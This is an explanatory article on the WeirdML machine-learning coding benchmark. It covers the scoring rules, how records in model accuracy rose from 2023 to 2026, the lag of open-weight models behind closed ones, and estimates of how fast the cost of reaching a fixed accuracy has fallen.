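# WeirdML: how frontier models' scores and costs have changed on an unusual machine-learning coding benchmark

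## How WeirdML produces a score and a cost

The WeirdML benchmark measures how well large language models solve unfamiliar machine-learning problems by writing code. A model reads a description of an unusual dataset, writes a program in PyTorch (a Python library for training neural networks), receives feedback on the program's performance, and tries again, up to five times. The benchmark records an accuracy and a cost in US dollars for each model, and its results go back to the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

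WeirdML was created by Håvard Tveit Ihle, an AI researcher and former cosmologist who, according to the podcast episode The Glitchatorio's *Saturated*, works at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and speaks only for himself. It began as an unfunded side project. In *Introducing the WeirdML Benchmark*, Ihle estimated that the work had taken two to four full-time weeks and that the API charges (fees for calling companies' models from a program) were probably less than $200. He also asked whether anyone would cover the larger bills to come. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, now provides funding for these costs, according to the benchmark's homepage, *WeirdML*.

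The research group Epoch AI republishes WeirdML results on its Benchmarking Hub, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists WeirdML among the inputs to its capability index. The WeirdML scores on the hub are Ihle's own rather than a second measurement. For benchmarks that other people run, Epoch AI takes scores from the official leaderboards where it can and relies on the creators to verify them.

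### One run, step by step

A run is one attempt by one model at one task. It starts with a prompt that describes the data and the goal, along with a short example script that loads the data and saves predictions. In Ihle's example in *WeirdML Time Horizons*, the predictions are random guesses, so the script shows only the file format. The model replies with a single Python script, which counts as one submission.

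An automated pipeline executes the script in a Docker container (an isolated environment) with one NVIDIA TITAN V graphics card and 12 GB of graphics memory. The script has 120 seconds to train something and write out its predictions. It has no internet access, and nothing it saves carries over to the next submission. The language model itself runs elsewhere, mostly on its provider's servers. (A reader of the original announcement asked how a 70-billion-parameter model could fit on a 12 GB card. It doesn't have to.)

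The pipeline then scores the predictions against test labels that the script cannot access. It sends the model the test accuracy and the script's terminal output, cut off at 8,000 characters, and the model can use both to revise its code. Each run allows five submissions, with four rounds of feedback between them, and the run's score is the highest of the five accuracies.

In *Agentic WeirdML*, which covers a variant with fewer restrictions, Ihle describes the regular procedure as submitting code "blind". The model cannot open the data directly, and testing an idea uses up one of its five submissions. Beyond the prompt, it learns about the dataset only from the output of those submissions.

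### Shapes (Hard) and the other public tasks

Ihle has published full descriptions of six tasks. Shapes (Hard) best illustrates what "weird" means here. The training set has 1,000 samples, each a list of 512 points in the plane. Some of the points lie along a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise. The shape's position, size and rotation are random in every sample. The script must identify the shape, and random guessing is right 20% of the time.

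Ihle posed this problem by hand to three chatbots in 2024, before the benchmark existed. They had a much larger graphics card and an hour of computing time, but none beat chance on the test set. *How good are LLMs at doing ML on an unknown dataset?* describes the failures, which show where standard methods fail. GPT-4o's script used a one-dimensional convolutional network, which looks for patterns among neighbouring entries in a list. But the order of the points is arbitrary, so neighbouring entries are unrelated, and the network could not fit even the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with a network that processes each point separately and then pools the results, which removes the dependence on order, but the test accuracy stayed at chance.

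Sonnet later tried a much better approach. It turned the list into a picture by counting the points in each cell of a grid, then gave the picture to a network designed for images. With only 1,000 samples, the network memorised the training pictures and did badly on new ones. The remedy is to train on randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled copies, so that the training data includes each shape in many positions. Sonnet's last submission began to do this but had bugs. After Ihle modified the code by hand, it reached about 70%.

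A few months later OpenAI's o1-preview got there by itself. Ihle's account in *o1-preview is pretty good at doing ML on an unknown dataset* illustrates how a run unfolds. The first submission processed points separately and did poorly on the test set. The second used the grid and reached 56%. The third added the shifted and rotated copies but stopped with an error. The fourth fixed the error and reached 77%. The fifth switched to a network already trained on photographs and fell to 41%. Under WeirdML's rules this run would score 77%, its best result, and the failed third submission and weaker fifth one would not lower the score.

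One good run is weak evidence, though. *WeirdML Benchmark*, the archived page for the benchmark's first version, reports that o1-preview averaged only 32% on Shapes (Hard) over five runs, with a smaller GPU and a ten-minute limit. Ihle now reports a best score of almost 90%, while most models still do little better than chance.

The other five public tasks are:

- **Shapes (Easy):** the same problem with position, size and rotation fixed; the better models have essentially solved it.
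- **Image Patch Shuffling (Easy):** put nine shuffled greyscale patches of a clothing picture back in their places.
- **Image Patch Shuffling (Hard):** the same with colour patches from a random part of a more varied photograph, so that a single patch no longer gives away its position.
- **Chess Game Outcome Prediction:** predict a white win, black win or draw from the moves of beginners' games; always answering "white" gets about 50%.
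- **Unsupervised Digit Recognition:** classify digits using 26 labelled examples and almost 16,000 unlabelled ones.

### From submissions to average accuracy

The headline WeirdML score is the average accuracy. If a(t, r, s) is the test accuracy of submission s in run r on task t, then:

```
run score(t, r)   = highest of a(t, r, 1), ..., a(t, r, 5)
task score(t)     = mean of run score(t, r) over all runs r on task t
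average accuracy  = (1/17) × sum of task score(t) over the 17 tasks
```

A submission that crashes, runs out of time or writes its results in the wrong format gets zero. Here is an invented example with two tasks and two runs on each:

| Task | Run | Accuracy of the five submissions (%) | Run score | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20, 45, 0, 60, 50 | 60 | |
| A | 2 | 0, 20, 25, 30, 30 | 30 | 45 |
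| B | 1 | 70, 80, 90, 85, 90 | 90 | |
| B | 2 | 0, 0, 80, 75, 0 | 80 | 85 |

The average accuracy is (45 + 85) / 2 = 65%, while the plain mean of all twenty submissions is 42.5%. The difference is large because the scoring rule doesn't penalize failures. Run 2 on task B scored 80% even though three of its five scripts were worthless.

A model can score above zero without any machine learning. Working scripts that only guessed at random would get about 20% on each shapes task, 11% on each patch task and perhaps 10% on digits, and always answering "white" would get 50% on chess. These scores average roughly 20% over the six public tasks. The equivalent figure for all 17 tasks depends on the unpublished ones.

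The best-of-five rule also inflates scores somewhat, because the same test set is used for feedback, for choosing the best submission and for the final score. Ihle was stricter in the 2024 experiment, and disqualified a 95% result from Sonnet on the easy shapes because the script had used the test set to choose among its own models. The inflation from chance alone is probably small. The shapes test set has 1,000 samples, so if five submissions each had a true accuracy of 50% and made independent errors, the best score would overstate that accuracy by just under two percentage points on average. Real submissions tend to fail on the same samples, which reduces the bias further.

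On version 1, Ihle compared five submissions with feedback against the best of five independent first submissions without any, using three models with more than 50 runs on every task. The submissions with feedback scored only slightly better, so most of the gain over a single try came from the extra attempts. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the reasoning model among the three, gained the most from feedback, and Ihle expected the difference to grow as models improved. For the early models at least, it seems wrong to read the score as a measure of debugging skill.

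### What the confidence interval covers

Ihle reports a 95% confidence interval around each average accuracy, estimated by bootstrap. This usually means drawing at random from the model's existing runs on each task, with repeats allowed, then recomputing the average accuracy, and doing both steps thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting averages.

The interval reflects the considerable variation between runs, since the same model can do well on a task once and fail it the next time. It does not reflect the choice of tasks. On version 1, the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 50.9%, ahead of o1-preview at 48.8%. On the digits task, Sonnet averaged 80% and o1-preview 36%. Without that task, o1-preview would have led by 51.4% to 45.1%. More runs would not have shown this dependence on one task, because both models' digits scores would have stayed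 roughly the same.

Each task has less effect on the average when there are 17, since a 17-point gain on one task raises the average by one point. Still, the published interval understates the uncertainty about whether one model is better than another at this kind of work in general, rather than just on these particular tasks. Ihle did resample the tasks for the time-horizon estimates in *WeirdML Time Horizons*.

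Models normally get at least five runs per task, or 85 in all, but o3-pro, Claude 4 Opus and GPT-4.5 got only two per task because of their price, and o1-pro was too expensive to run at all. Scores from two runs are noisier, and their confidence intervals may understate that noise. If Ihle uses the plain form of the bootstrap, the intervals will be around 30% too narrow with two runs per task, compared with about 10% with five.

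### Cost per run and the accuracy-cost frontier

Cost per run is the average API charge in US dollars for all the model calls in one run. Providers charge by the token (a word or a piece of one), including tokens for any reasoning a model writes before it answers, so a low price per token doesn't guarantee a cheap run. Many models also have an effort setting that controls how much they reason, and the results can list one model at several settings, each with its own accuracy and cost.

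The cost includes failed runs, so it is the price of an attempt rather than a solution. It excludes the computer that runs the scripts; for version 1, Ihle used hardware at work. Ihle estimated API charges of about $2 per run for o1-preview. At that rate, five runs on each of 17 tasks would cost $170, close to the upper limit Ihle gave for the whole of version 1.

Ihle compares models by plotting accuracy against cost per run and tracing the accuracy-cost frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both. Suppose model A scores 40% at $0.01 per run, model B 60% at $0.10 and model C 55% at $0.30. A and B are on the frontier, but C is not, because B is both cheaper and more accurate. If model D is then released and scores 62% at $0.05, B drops off, while A stays as the cheapest option. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* uses the movement of this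 frontier to estimate how fast costs fall. Because the frontier is based on measured averages, a few lucky runs can put a model on it when a nearby model is actually just as good.

### Versions 1 and 2

Everything above about current scores refers to version 2. The two versions share a name and a procedure but differ in most of the settings that affect the result:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
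| Tasks | 6 | 19 in summer 2025, now 17 |
| Time limit per submission | 600 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Usual minimum of runs per task | 15 | 5 |
| Published task descriptions | all 6 | the original 6 |

The 19 tasks were the original six plus thirteen new ones. Ihle averaged over all 19 in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 post. The homepage now averages over 17, although the task description there still gives the number of new tasks as thirteen. Ihle does not explain there which two were dropped or why. A model's score in a 2025 post may therefore differ from its score in the current data even if nobody has run the model again.

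Ihle has released only the names of the new tasks, so that they work as a hidden test set whose contents are not online. Public tasks lack this protection. When no model could beat chance on one of them, Image Patch Shuffling (Hard), Ihle explained the missing approach in the version 1 announcement. It was to use the known positions in the training data to rebuild the original pictures, alter them, and cut them up again to get many more training examples. Any model later trained on that text has been exposed to the main hint. The new tasks are only partly protected, because each evaluation still sends the prompts to the company that serves the model.

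Scores from the two versions do not belong in one trend. The tasks differ, and a script that needs five minutes of training can succeed under the old limit and fail under the new one. A combined chart would also show false declines. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 48.8% on version 1, whereas Ihle has described 43.2% on version 2 as comparable to o1, its full successor, so the later model would look weaker. There is also little need to combine the scores, because Ihle has run the major older models on version 2, back to the GPT-4 snapshot of June 2023, the earliest one still available with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) long enough for the tasks.

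## How to read the accuracy record from 2023 to 2026

The version 2 record begins with GPT-4 in June 2023. By the summer of 2026, the highest score Ihle had reported was 91.9%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Companies have released newer models since then, so the top score may now be higher.

A record model had the highest average accuracy of any model released up to its release date. *WeirdML Time Horizons* lists ten record models up to February 2026 with their release months but not their accuracies, so several rows below give a range that follows from Ihle's other statements.

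| Release | Record model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | below o1-preview |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | below o1-preview |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | below o1-preview |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | about 43 to 60 |
| April 2025 | o4-mini (high) | about 43 to 60 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro (high) | 55 to 60 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | 55 to 70 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (high) | about 70 |
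| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 72.2 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (adaptive) | 77.9 |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 84.9 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87.8 at release, 91.9 (max) |

The ranges are based on a few known figures. The benchmark's homepage, *WeirdML*, tracks costs at every five-point level of accuracy, and in mid-2025 the highest level any model had reached was 55%. o3-pro held the record then, so it scored between 55% and 60%, and every earlier record was below 60%. OpenAI's o1, which Ihle places near 43%, never took the record from o1-preview, so o1-preview must have scored about 43% or more. The figure for Gemini 3 Pro comes from a later model, GLM 5.2, which matched it at 70.1%.

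GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, may also belong in the table. Smith, writing for the news site Aigazine, put it at 79.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 77.9%. Another secondary figure for it is 77.9%, the same as Opus 4.6, and Ihle's list ends with Opus 4.6 and omits GPT-5.3 Codex. It seems safest to treat the two models as roughly level. This doesn't affect the yearly rates below, because they use only the first and last scores of a period and GPT-5.3 Codex falls in between.

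The two scores for Fable 5 matter more. The newsletter writer thezvi reported 87.8% at release in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, without naming an effort setting. Ihle later reported 91.9% for the "max" setting, in a post quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*. Extra reasoning probably explains most of the difference. But Fable 5 also launched with filters that made some advanced machine-learning requests fail on the API, and it is unclear whether they blocked any WeirdML calls.

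### Points gained per year

One way to calculate a yearly rate is to compare the records at the start and end of a year. For 2026, the calculation below stops at Fable 5 in June and doubles the half-year gain.

| Period | Models compared | Points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | o1-preview to GPT-5.2 | 12 to 29 | 12 to 29 |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.2 to Fable 5, release score | 15.6 | 31 |
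| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.2 to Fable 5 (max) | 19.7 | 39 |

Even with the lower score for Fable 5, the record rose faster in early 2026 than the highest possible figure for 2025.

The gain for 2024, in points, is o1-preview's score minus GPT-4's, and both scores are in the data file on the homepage. Ihle also used the same runs to estimate how long a task each model can handle. These time horizons suggest that progress was faster in 2024 than in 2025. They rose about fifteenfold from GPT-4 to o1-preview, from 24 minutes to 6.2 hours, and then about fivefold from o1-preview to GPT-5.2.

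The record has so few steps that all these rates are sensitive to the choice of models, and a rate quoted without its start and end models is close to meaningless. The 2026 rate of 39 points a year is calculated only up to June. If no model had beaten 91.9% by early December, the same 19.7 points would be spread over eleven months, and the rate would be about 21. Starting from Opus 4.6 in February instead of GPT-5.2 gives 14 points in four months, or 42 a year. The rate is about zero from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released later that summer and which scored 91.8%.

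The clearest example is the step to o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Its time horizon was more than three times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released three months earlier. This is the proportionally largest step in Ihle's list and the only one where the 95% confidence intervals of the old and new record models do not overlap. A trend that starts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet includes this jump, but one that starts with o1-preview leaves it out and begins with seven months in which no tested model did better.

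That pause may partly reflect which models Ihle could test. He did not test o1-pro, a stronger version of o1 that came out during those seven months. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, is also missing because Google no longer offers it on the API. Either model could have held the record for a while. The record also depends on the choice of tasks. The October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet led on version 1 but did not take the record on version 2.

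Any list of records is also biased slightly upward. Ihle tests many models, some at several effort settings, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be somewhat inflated by luck. This bias is unlikely to matter for a rise of 20 points, but it could easily account for a lead of one or two.

### Why equal gains are not equal near the top

A gain of five points means something different at 50% than at 85%. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the remaining errors, and going from 85% to 90% removes a third of them. Log-odds are a common way to adjust for this. If p is the average accuracy written as a fraction, then:

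```
log-odds(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

50% to 55%:  0.00 to 0.20, a gain of 0.20
85% to 90%:  1.73 to 2.20, a gain of 0.46
```

On this scale the second gain is more than twice as large as the first. The recent records include a real case of the same thing:

| Step | Points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.7 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5 | 7.0 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.5 to Claude Fable 5 (max) | 7.0 | 0.70 |

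The last two steps each raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. But GPT-5.5 reduced the error rate by about a third, from Opus 4.6's 22.1% to 15.1%, while Fable 5 reduced it by almost half, to 8.1%.

Using log-odds also changes the yearly comparison. The record rose by between 0.55 and 1.23 in log-odds during 2025, depending on o1-preview's exact score. In the first half of 2026 it rose by 1.47 using Fable 5's "max" score, or 1.02 using its release score. With the "max" score, the record therefore rose more in those six months than in all of 2025. In points, this is uncertain because the 2026 gain of 19.7 is within the range for 2025.

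Log-odds can also mislead, because the formula treats 100% as the highest possible score, and the true limit on WeirdML is probably lower, for reasons given below. If no script could average more than 95%, for example, we would replace p / (1 − p) with p / (0.95 − p), and the log-odds gain from GPT-5.5 to Fable 5 would be 1.26 instead of 0.70. Nobody knows the real limit, so log-odds gains above 90% or so are quite uncertain.

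The average also hides how much a model's scores differ between tasks. A model that scores 99% on half the tasks and 71% on the rest has the same average, and therefore the same log-odds, as a model that scores 85% on every task, though the two have different improvements left to make. Calculating log-odds for each task before averaging would avoid this, but a perfect score on any task would make the result infinite.

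A script that runs but only guesses still scores higher than one that crashes. Some of the early progress at the bottom of the scale may therefore reflect models learning to write code that runs, rather than code that finds the pattern in the data.

### How close the benchmark is to its limit

To judge how much room is left for improvement, Ihle averages the best score any model has reached on each of the 17 tasks. *Agentic WeirdML* gives this average as 92.3% in spring 2026, before Fable 5 and Opus 5. No single model had scored that high.

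Ihle calls the figure a known upper bound, but it applies only to the models tested up to then. According to a post that thezvi quotes, Opus 5 has since set new best scores on 8 of the 17 tasks, counting its "high" and "max" settings together, so the best-per-task average must now be above 92.3%. Still, Fable 5's overall score is within half a point of what choosing the best earlier model for each task would have achieved a few months before.

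The tasks differ a lot in how much room they leave for improvement. Shapes (Easy) has almost none left, and the best models now do consistently well on the digits task, which held o1-preview back on version 1. Accuracy on chess prediction has barely changed since version 1 and seems stuck at about 80%. Ihle thinks a better approach could beat that, but some outcomes are probably impossible to predict from the moves alone. Beginners can lose a winning position, and the task removes the last move from half of the games so that a model cannot tell the winner from who moved last.

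Chess can explain only a small part of the distance to 100%, though. If the highest possible chess score were 80% and every other task could reach 100%, the average could still reach 98.8%. The spring figure of 92.3% leaves about 131 points missing across the 17 tasks. Chess accounts for around 20 of these and Shapes (Hard), with a best score of almost 90%, for a little over 10. The other 100 or so are spread over fifteen tasks, at nearly seven points each. Noise in the data that no method can remove may account for some of these points, and better methods might gain others. The hidden tasks make it hard for outsiders to tell how many points fall into each group.

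Most of the recent progress seems to have come from models failing less often. Fable 5 was the first model to average above 70% on every task. Results from the agentic variant, in which a model can explore the data before it submits, also suggest this. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 76.4% to 87.9% in that variant, and Ihle found that the gain came mostly from scoring reliably near the best known result on each task, with few new highs. The gain closed about 11 of the 16 points between Opus 4.7's standard score and the best-per-task average.

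We should expect the curve to flatten even if models keep improving at the same pace. From 91.9%, the record can rise by at most 8.1 points, which is less than it gained between February and June 2026. Even a perfect score by the end of 2026 would make the year's gain 27.8 points, below the top of the range for 2025. The curve also doesn't show improvements in cost. Opus 5 doesn't appear on a chart of record accuracies, although it matched Fable 5 at what Ihle described as a fraction of the cost.

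A slowdown in mid-2025 would have been much stronger evidence of a plateau in this kind of work. If the record had stayed below 60% for a year, models would have been failing at tasks on which scores of 90% or better later turned out to be possible. It is therefore useful to compare the record with the best-per-task average. A record that stalls well below that average suggests that models have stopped improving at these tasks, or at least at doing them reliably. If the two are almost equal, we can no longer learn much from the benchmark about whether models are still improving.

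Small differences at the top are also uninformative. Fable 5 leads Opus 5 by 0.1 points at the "max" setting, and a 1.7-point change on a single task would reverse their order.

### How far open-weight models are behind

An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, while a closed model is available only through its developer or the developer's partners. Ihle compares the two groups by delay, which is the time between the first closed model reaching a given accuracy and the first open-weight model reaching it. Comparing dates at the same score avoids some of the problems with comparing points.

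Ihle first did this in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, when the best scores were still below 60%. According to the summary on Ihle's htihle blog, the gap was not shrinking, and closed models such as o1 and o3 still had a substantial lead over open-weight models months after their release.

Later results give a rough update on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Aigazine reported 42.1% for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and ranked it second among open-weight models behind OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, was therefore the first open-weight model to pass 42.1%. Closed models had reached that level by September 2024, with o1-preview, so the delay was at least eleven months. At around 70%, the delay was about seven months, from Gemini 3 Pro to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that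 scored 70.1% in June 2026.

The delay seems to have shortened, but two comparisons are weak evidence of a trend, and both depend on the score level chosen. GLM 5.2 only just matched Gemini 3 Pro. If it had scored slightly lower, the delay at that level would have continued until the next strong open-weight release. GLM 5.2 also fell short of the 72.2% that GPT-5.2 had reached six months earlier.

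A delay can be measured only after an open-weight model has caught up, so the completed delays understate how far open-weight models lag. When GLM 5.2 came out, closed models had passed 77.9% four months earlier and 84.9% in the spring, and no open-weight model had yet matched either score. GLM 5.2 scored 17.7 points below Fable 5's release score and 21.8 points below Fable 5's score at "max".

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is the obvious next test. Willison (2026) covered the release of its weights on July 27, when seven providers were already offering the model. K3 was close to the best closed models on some other benchmarks. According to thezvi, Opus 5 was only slightly ahead of it on an index from the testing company Vals AI, and K3 led a benchmark of legal tasks. WeirdML measures something different, so these results don't show where K3 belongs on Ihle's timeline. A WeirdML score just above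 77.9% would mean a delay of about five months, counted from Opus 4.6 in February, and a score above 84.9% would mean about three.

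## How to measure the change in cost

On WeirdML, the cost of reaching a given accuracy has fallen steeply, while the cost of a run with the best model has risen. GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per run. By the summer of 2025, Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, matched GPT-4's accuracy for about $0.0014. But a run with GPT-5.5, the record model of spring 2026, cost about $2.60. Any description of a cost trend therefore needs to specify whether accuracy is held fixed or rises with the record.

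### The cost of a fixed accuracy

Ihle estimated the fall in cost at fixed accuracy in 2025, using models released from June 2023 to that summer. The method works as follows:

1. Set accuracy thresholds every five points from 5% to 55%, the highest threshold any model had then reached. This gives eleven thresholds.
2. For each threshold and each month, find the lowest cost per run among the models released so far that reach it.
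3. Divide by the cost at the time a model first reached the threshold, so that every curve starts at 1.
4. Take the base-2 logarithm, so that each halving of the cost lowers the value by 1.
5. Combine the monthly values for all thresholds and fit a straight line against time. The halving time is the number of months in which the line falls by 1.

Suppose the first model to reach 40% costs $0.80 per run, and four months later another model reaches it at $0.20 per run. The curve for 40% stays at 0 for four months and then drops to −2. Sampling by month gives every month the same weight, regardless of how many models came out that month.

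Ihle fitted the line in three ways. A halving time of h months means that the cost falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) a year:

| Fitting method | Where it assumes the errors are | Halving time (months) | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | cost | 2.37 | 33-fold |
| Deming regression | cost and timing | 1.99 | 65-fold |
| Inverse least squares | timing | 1.67 | 146-fold |

The results differ because the points are scattered around the line. Ordinary least squares minimises the vertical distances from the points to the line, which makes the slope flatter, while inverse least squares minimises the horizontal distances, which makes it steeper. Deming regression allows for errors in both timing and cost, and its result depends on their assumed ratio. Ihle set the timing error, in months, to twice the cost error, in halvings. This gave a halving time of 1.99 months, which Ihle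 used for the headline claim that costs halve roughly every two months.

If every point were on the line, the three methods would give the same halving time. The ratio of the lowest halving time to the highest (1.67 / 2.37) is the R² of the fit, so time accounts for about 70% of the variation in log cost.

Ihle considers the three figures a rough range of reasonable choices. The yearly factors differ more than fourfold, although the range looks narrow in months. Ordinary least squares is the usual choice for predicting the cost at a future date, because it estimates the average log cost at each date. A forecast should therefore start from 33-fold a year rather than 65-fold.

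### The GPT-4 example

The fall from $0.60 to $0.0014 is about 430-fold, or 8.7 halvings. Converting this into a halving time requires an end date, and there are at least three candidates:

| End date | Months since GPT-4 | Halving time (months) | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.3 70B | 18 | 2.1 | 57-fold |
| June 2025, when Ihle ran most of the open-weight models | 24 | 2.7 | 21-fold |
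| August 2025, when the data end | 26 | 3.0 | 16-fold |

Stopping in December 2024 exaggerates the rate, because the period ends right after a large drop. It also requires assuming that the price was already $0.0014 on the day of release. The later end dates give better estimates of the average rate because they include the months when Llama 3.3 70B remained the cheapest option.

The example also shows why we shouldn't extend the headline rate over several years. If costs had halved every 1.99 months for two years, they would have fallen about 4,300-fold, ten times the actual fall in this example. Even halving every 2.37 months would have produced a 1,100-fold fall. Ihle describes the two-year declines as often more than 100-fold, a much weaker claim. The fitted rate seems to describe the first months after a model reaches a threshold better than later years.

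### Weak points in the estimate

Ihle ran the models in mid-2025 and treated the prices at that time as if they had applied since each model's release. This mostly causes little error for closed models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found only one case of a closed model's token price changing. The method is less reliable for open-weight models because several companies can serve the same model. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* notes that these companies' prices vary considerably and that a model's own developer often charges more than other providers.

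If an open-weight model was more expensive at release than in mid-2025, Ihle's data show the fall in cost earlier than it happened. Ihle expects the error to be small, since open-weight models strongly influence the data only from 2025. The error could still matter for the GPT-4 example, which depends on a single open-weight model from December 2024.

The order of releases also affects the curves. OpenAI released o1-preview and the cheaper o1-mini on the same day, so the curve for 35% starts at o1-mini's cost. If o1-preview had come out a day earlier, the curve would have started much higher and dropped a day later, even though the technology was the same. Monthly sampling reduces such effects but does not remove them.

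The eleven thresholds overlap heavily, because a cheap model that scores 50% can lower the curves for 50%, 45%, 40% and so on at once. Ihle therefore did not calculate an error bar that treats the thresholds as independent. The range from 1.67 to 2.37 months reflects only the choice of fitting method, and the full uncertainty is larger.

Unlike the higher thresholds, the 5%, 10% and 15% thresholds probably mainly measure the cost of getting a model to write code that runs, because guessing alone earns some accuracy.

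As a check, Ihle repeated the analysis on Aider Polyglot, a benchmark of 225 programming exercises in six languages. The halving times were 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months, in the same order as in the table above. The first is close to the WeirdML figure, but the three correspond to yearly cost reductions of about 31-fold, 365-fold and 3,200-fold. The R² is only about 0.42. Ihle's Aider data went back little more than a year and lacked many small, cheap models that could have lowered the cost at the lower thresholds. The check supports a rapid fall in cost but does little to narrow down the rate.

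The estimate also needs updating, because the two-month halving time describes only 2023 to mid-2025. The cost charts on *WeirdML* stop at 55% accuracy, and models have since reached accuracies of up to 90%. Anyone could use the CSV file of results on the homepage to repeat the fit with 2026 models and higher thresholds.

### Estimates from other benchmarks

Ihle compared the result with a March 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, which found that prices at a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The full range corresponds to halving times of 1.2 to 3.8 months, which includes all three WeirdML figures. But Epoch AI measured the price per token, while WeirdML's cost per run also depends on how many tokens a model uses. A tenfold fall in the token price saves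 no money if a newer model uses ten times as many tokens to get the same score.

Gundlach and colleagues also accounted for token use by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available at the time. They then estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed over time. It fell about 5-fold to 10-fold a year on science questions, competition mathematics and software engineering, although the software estimate was too uncertain to rule out no decline. These figures cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. With all models included, the declines were smaller by almost a factor of two.

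The most recent of these estimates, from September 2026, is in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research at Epoch AI. Roodman and Bye used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. They found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell by an average of 13-fold a year, halving about every 3.2 months. The cost fell faster for mathematics (16-fold to 19-fold a year) than for games (7-fold to 10-fold).

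Much of the difference from Ihle's result may come from how recently models first reached each performance level. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a level, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition lowers the price. The initial rate halves the cost every 1.9 months, almost the same as Ihle's headline figure. At least five of Ihle's eleven thresholds, from 35% up, had less than a year of data, so recently reached levels weighed heavily in the fit.

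The GPT-4 example also fits this pattern. If the rate had slowed steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years, it would have averaged about 19-fold a year, close to the actual fall of 21-fold to June 2025. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar contrast on the science questions, where the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year and the cost of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold.

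*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives a much lower estimate. It adjusted the posted prices of 3,208 models for quality, using benchmark scores, and found that the adjusted price per token fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. This index covers prices across the market, whereas Ihle tracked only the cheapest model at each threshold. Buyers who always switch to the cheapest adequate model should see prices fall faster than those who don't. The result also depends strongly on which benchmarks are used. Excluding those with signs of contamination (test material that may have leaked into training data) shifted the yearly change by 0.49 log points.

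| Estimate | What stays fixed | What counts as cost | Fall per year | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ihle, 2025 | WeirdML accuracy | API charge per run, cheapest model | 33- to 146-fold | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | score on one of six benchmarks | price per token | 9- to 900-fold | 1.2 to 3.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | score on one of three benchmarks | tokens used times lowest price | 5- to 10-fold | 3.6 to 5.2 |
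| Roodman and Bye | score on one of five benchmarks | cheapest cost of reaching the score | 13-fold | 3.2 |
| Zhu | estimated model quality | posted price per token | 2.1-fold | 11.4 |

All of these estimates use benchmark scores to judge whether two models are equally good. Epoch AI has cautioned that this may exaggerate the fall in cost, because distilled models (small models trained to imitate larger ones) tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. WeirdML's hidden tasks offer some protection against memorised answers, but not against this problem. Llama 3.3 70B matched GPT-4 at writing small machine-learning scripts, but it may not match GPT-4 at everything else users want.

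### The cost of the best score

The cost of running a record model has moved in the opposite direction. Ihle has given approximate figures for three of the record models:

| Record model | Release | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | about $0.60 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | about $2 (on version 1) |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Spring 2026 | about $2.60 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5.5, the cost rose 4.3-fold in a little under three years, or about 1.7-fold a year. The rise was probably not steady, though three points are too few to show its path. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record model of June 2024, launched at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $30 and $60 for GPT-4. The cost of the record therefore probably fell for a few months before rising again with o1-preview.

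On other benchmarks, the cost of the best score has risen faster, by 3-fold to 18-fold a year according to Gundlach and colleagues. Their data begin in April 2024, after the early price cuts, which probably explains part of the difference. WeirdML also limits a run to five responses, so a model cannot keep adding to the cost by retrying until it succeeds.

Bills can rise while prices fall. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the price of inference (running a trained model) falls tenfold, but a small improvement in the score takes a hundred times as much inference. The best score then costs ten times as much. Zhu found a milder form of this in 2025 and 2026. Token prices fell, but reasoning models used so many more tokens that the price of a completed task stopped falling.

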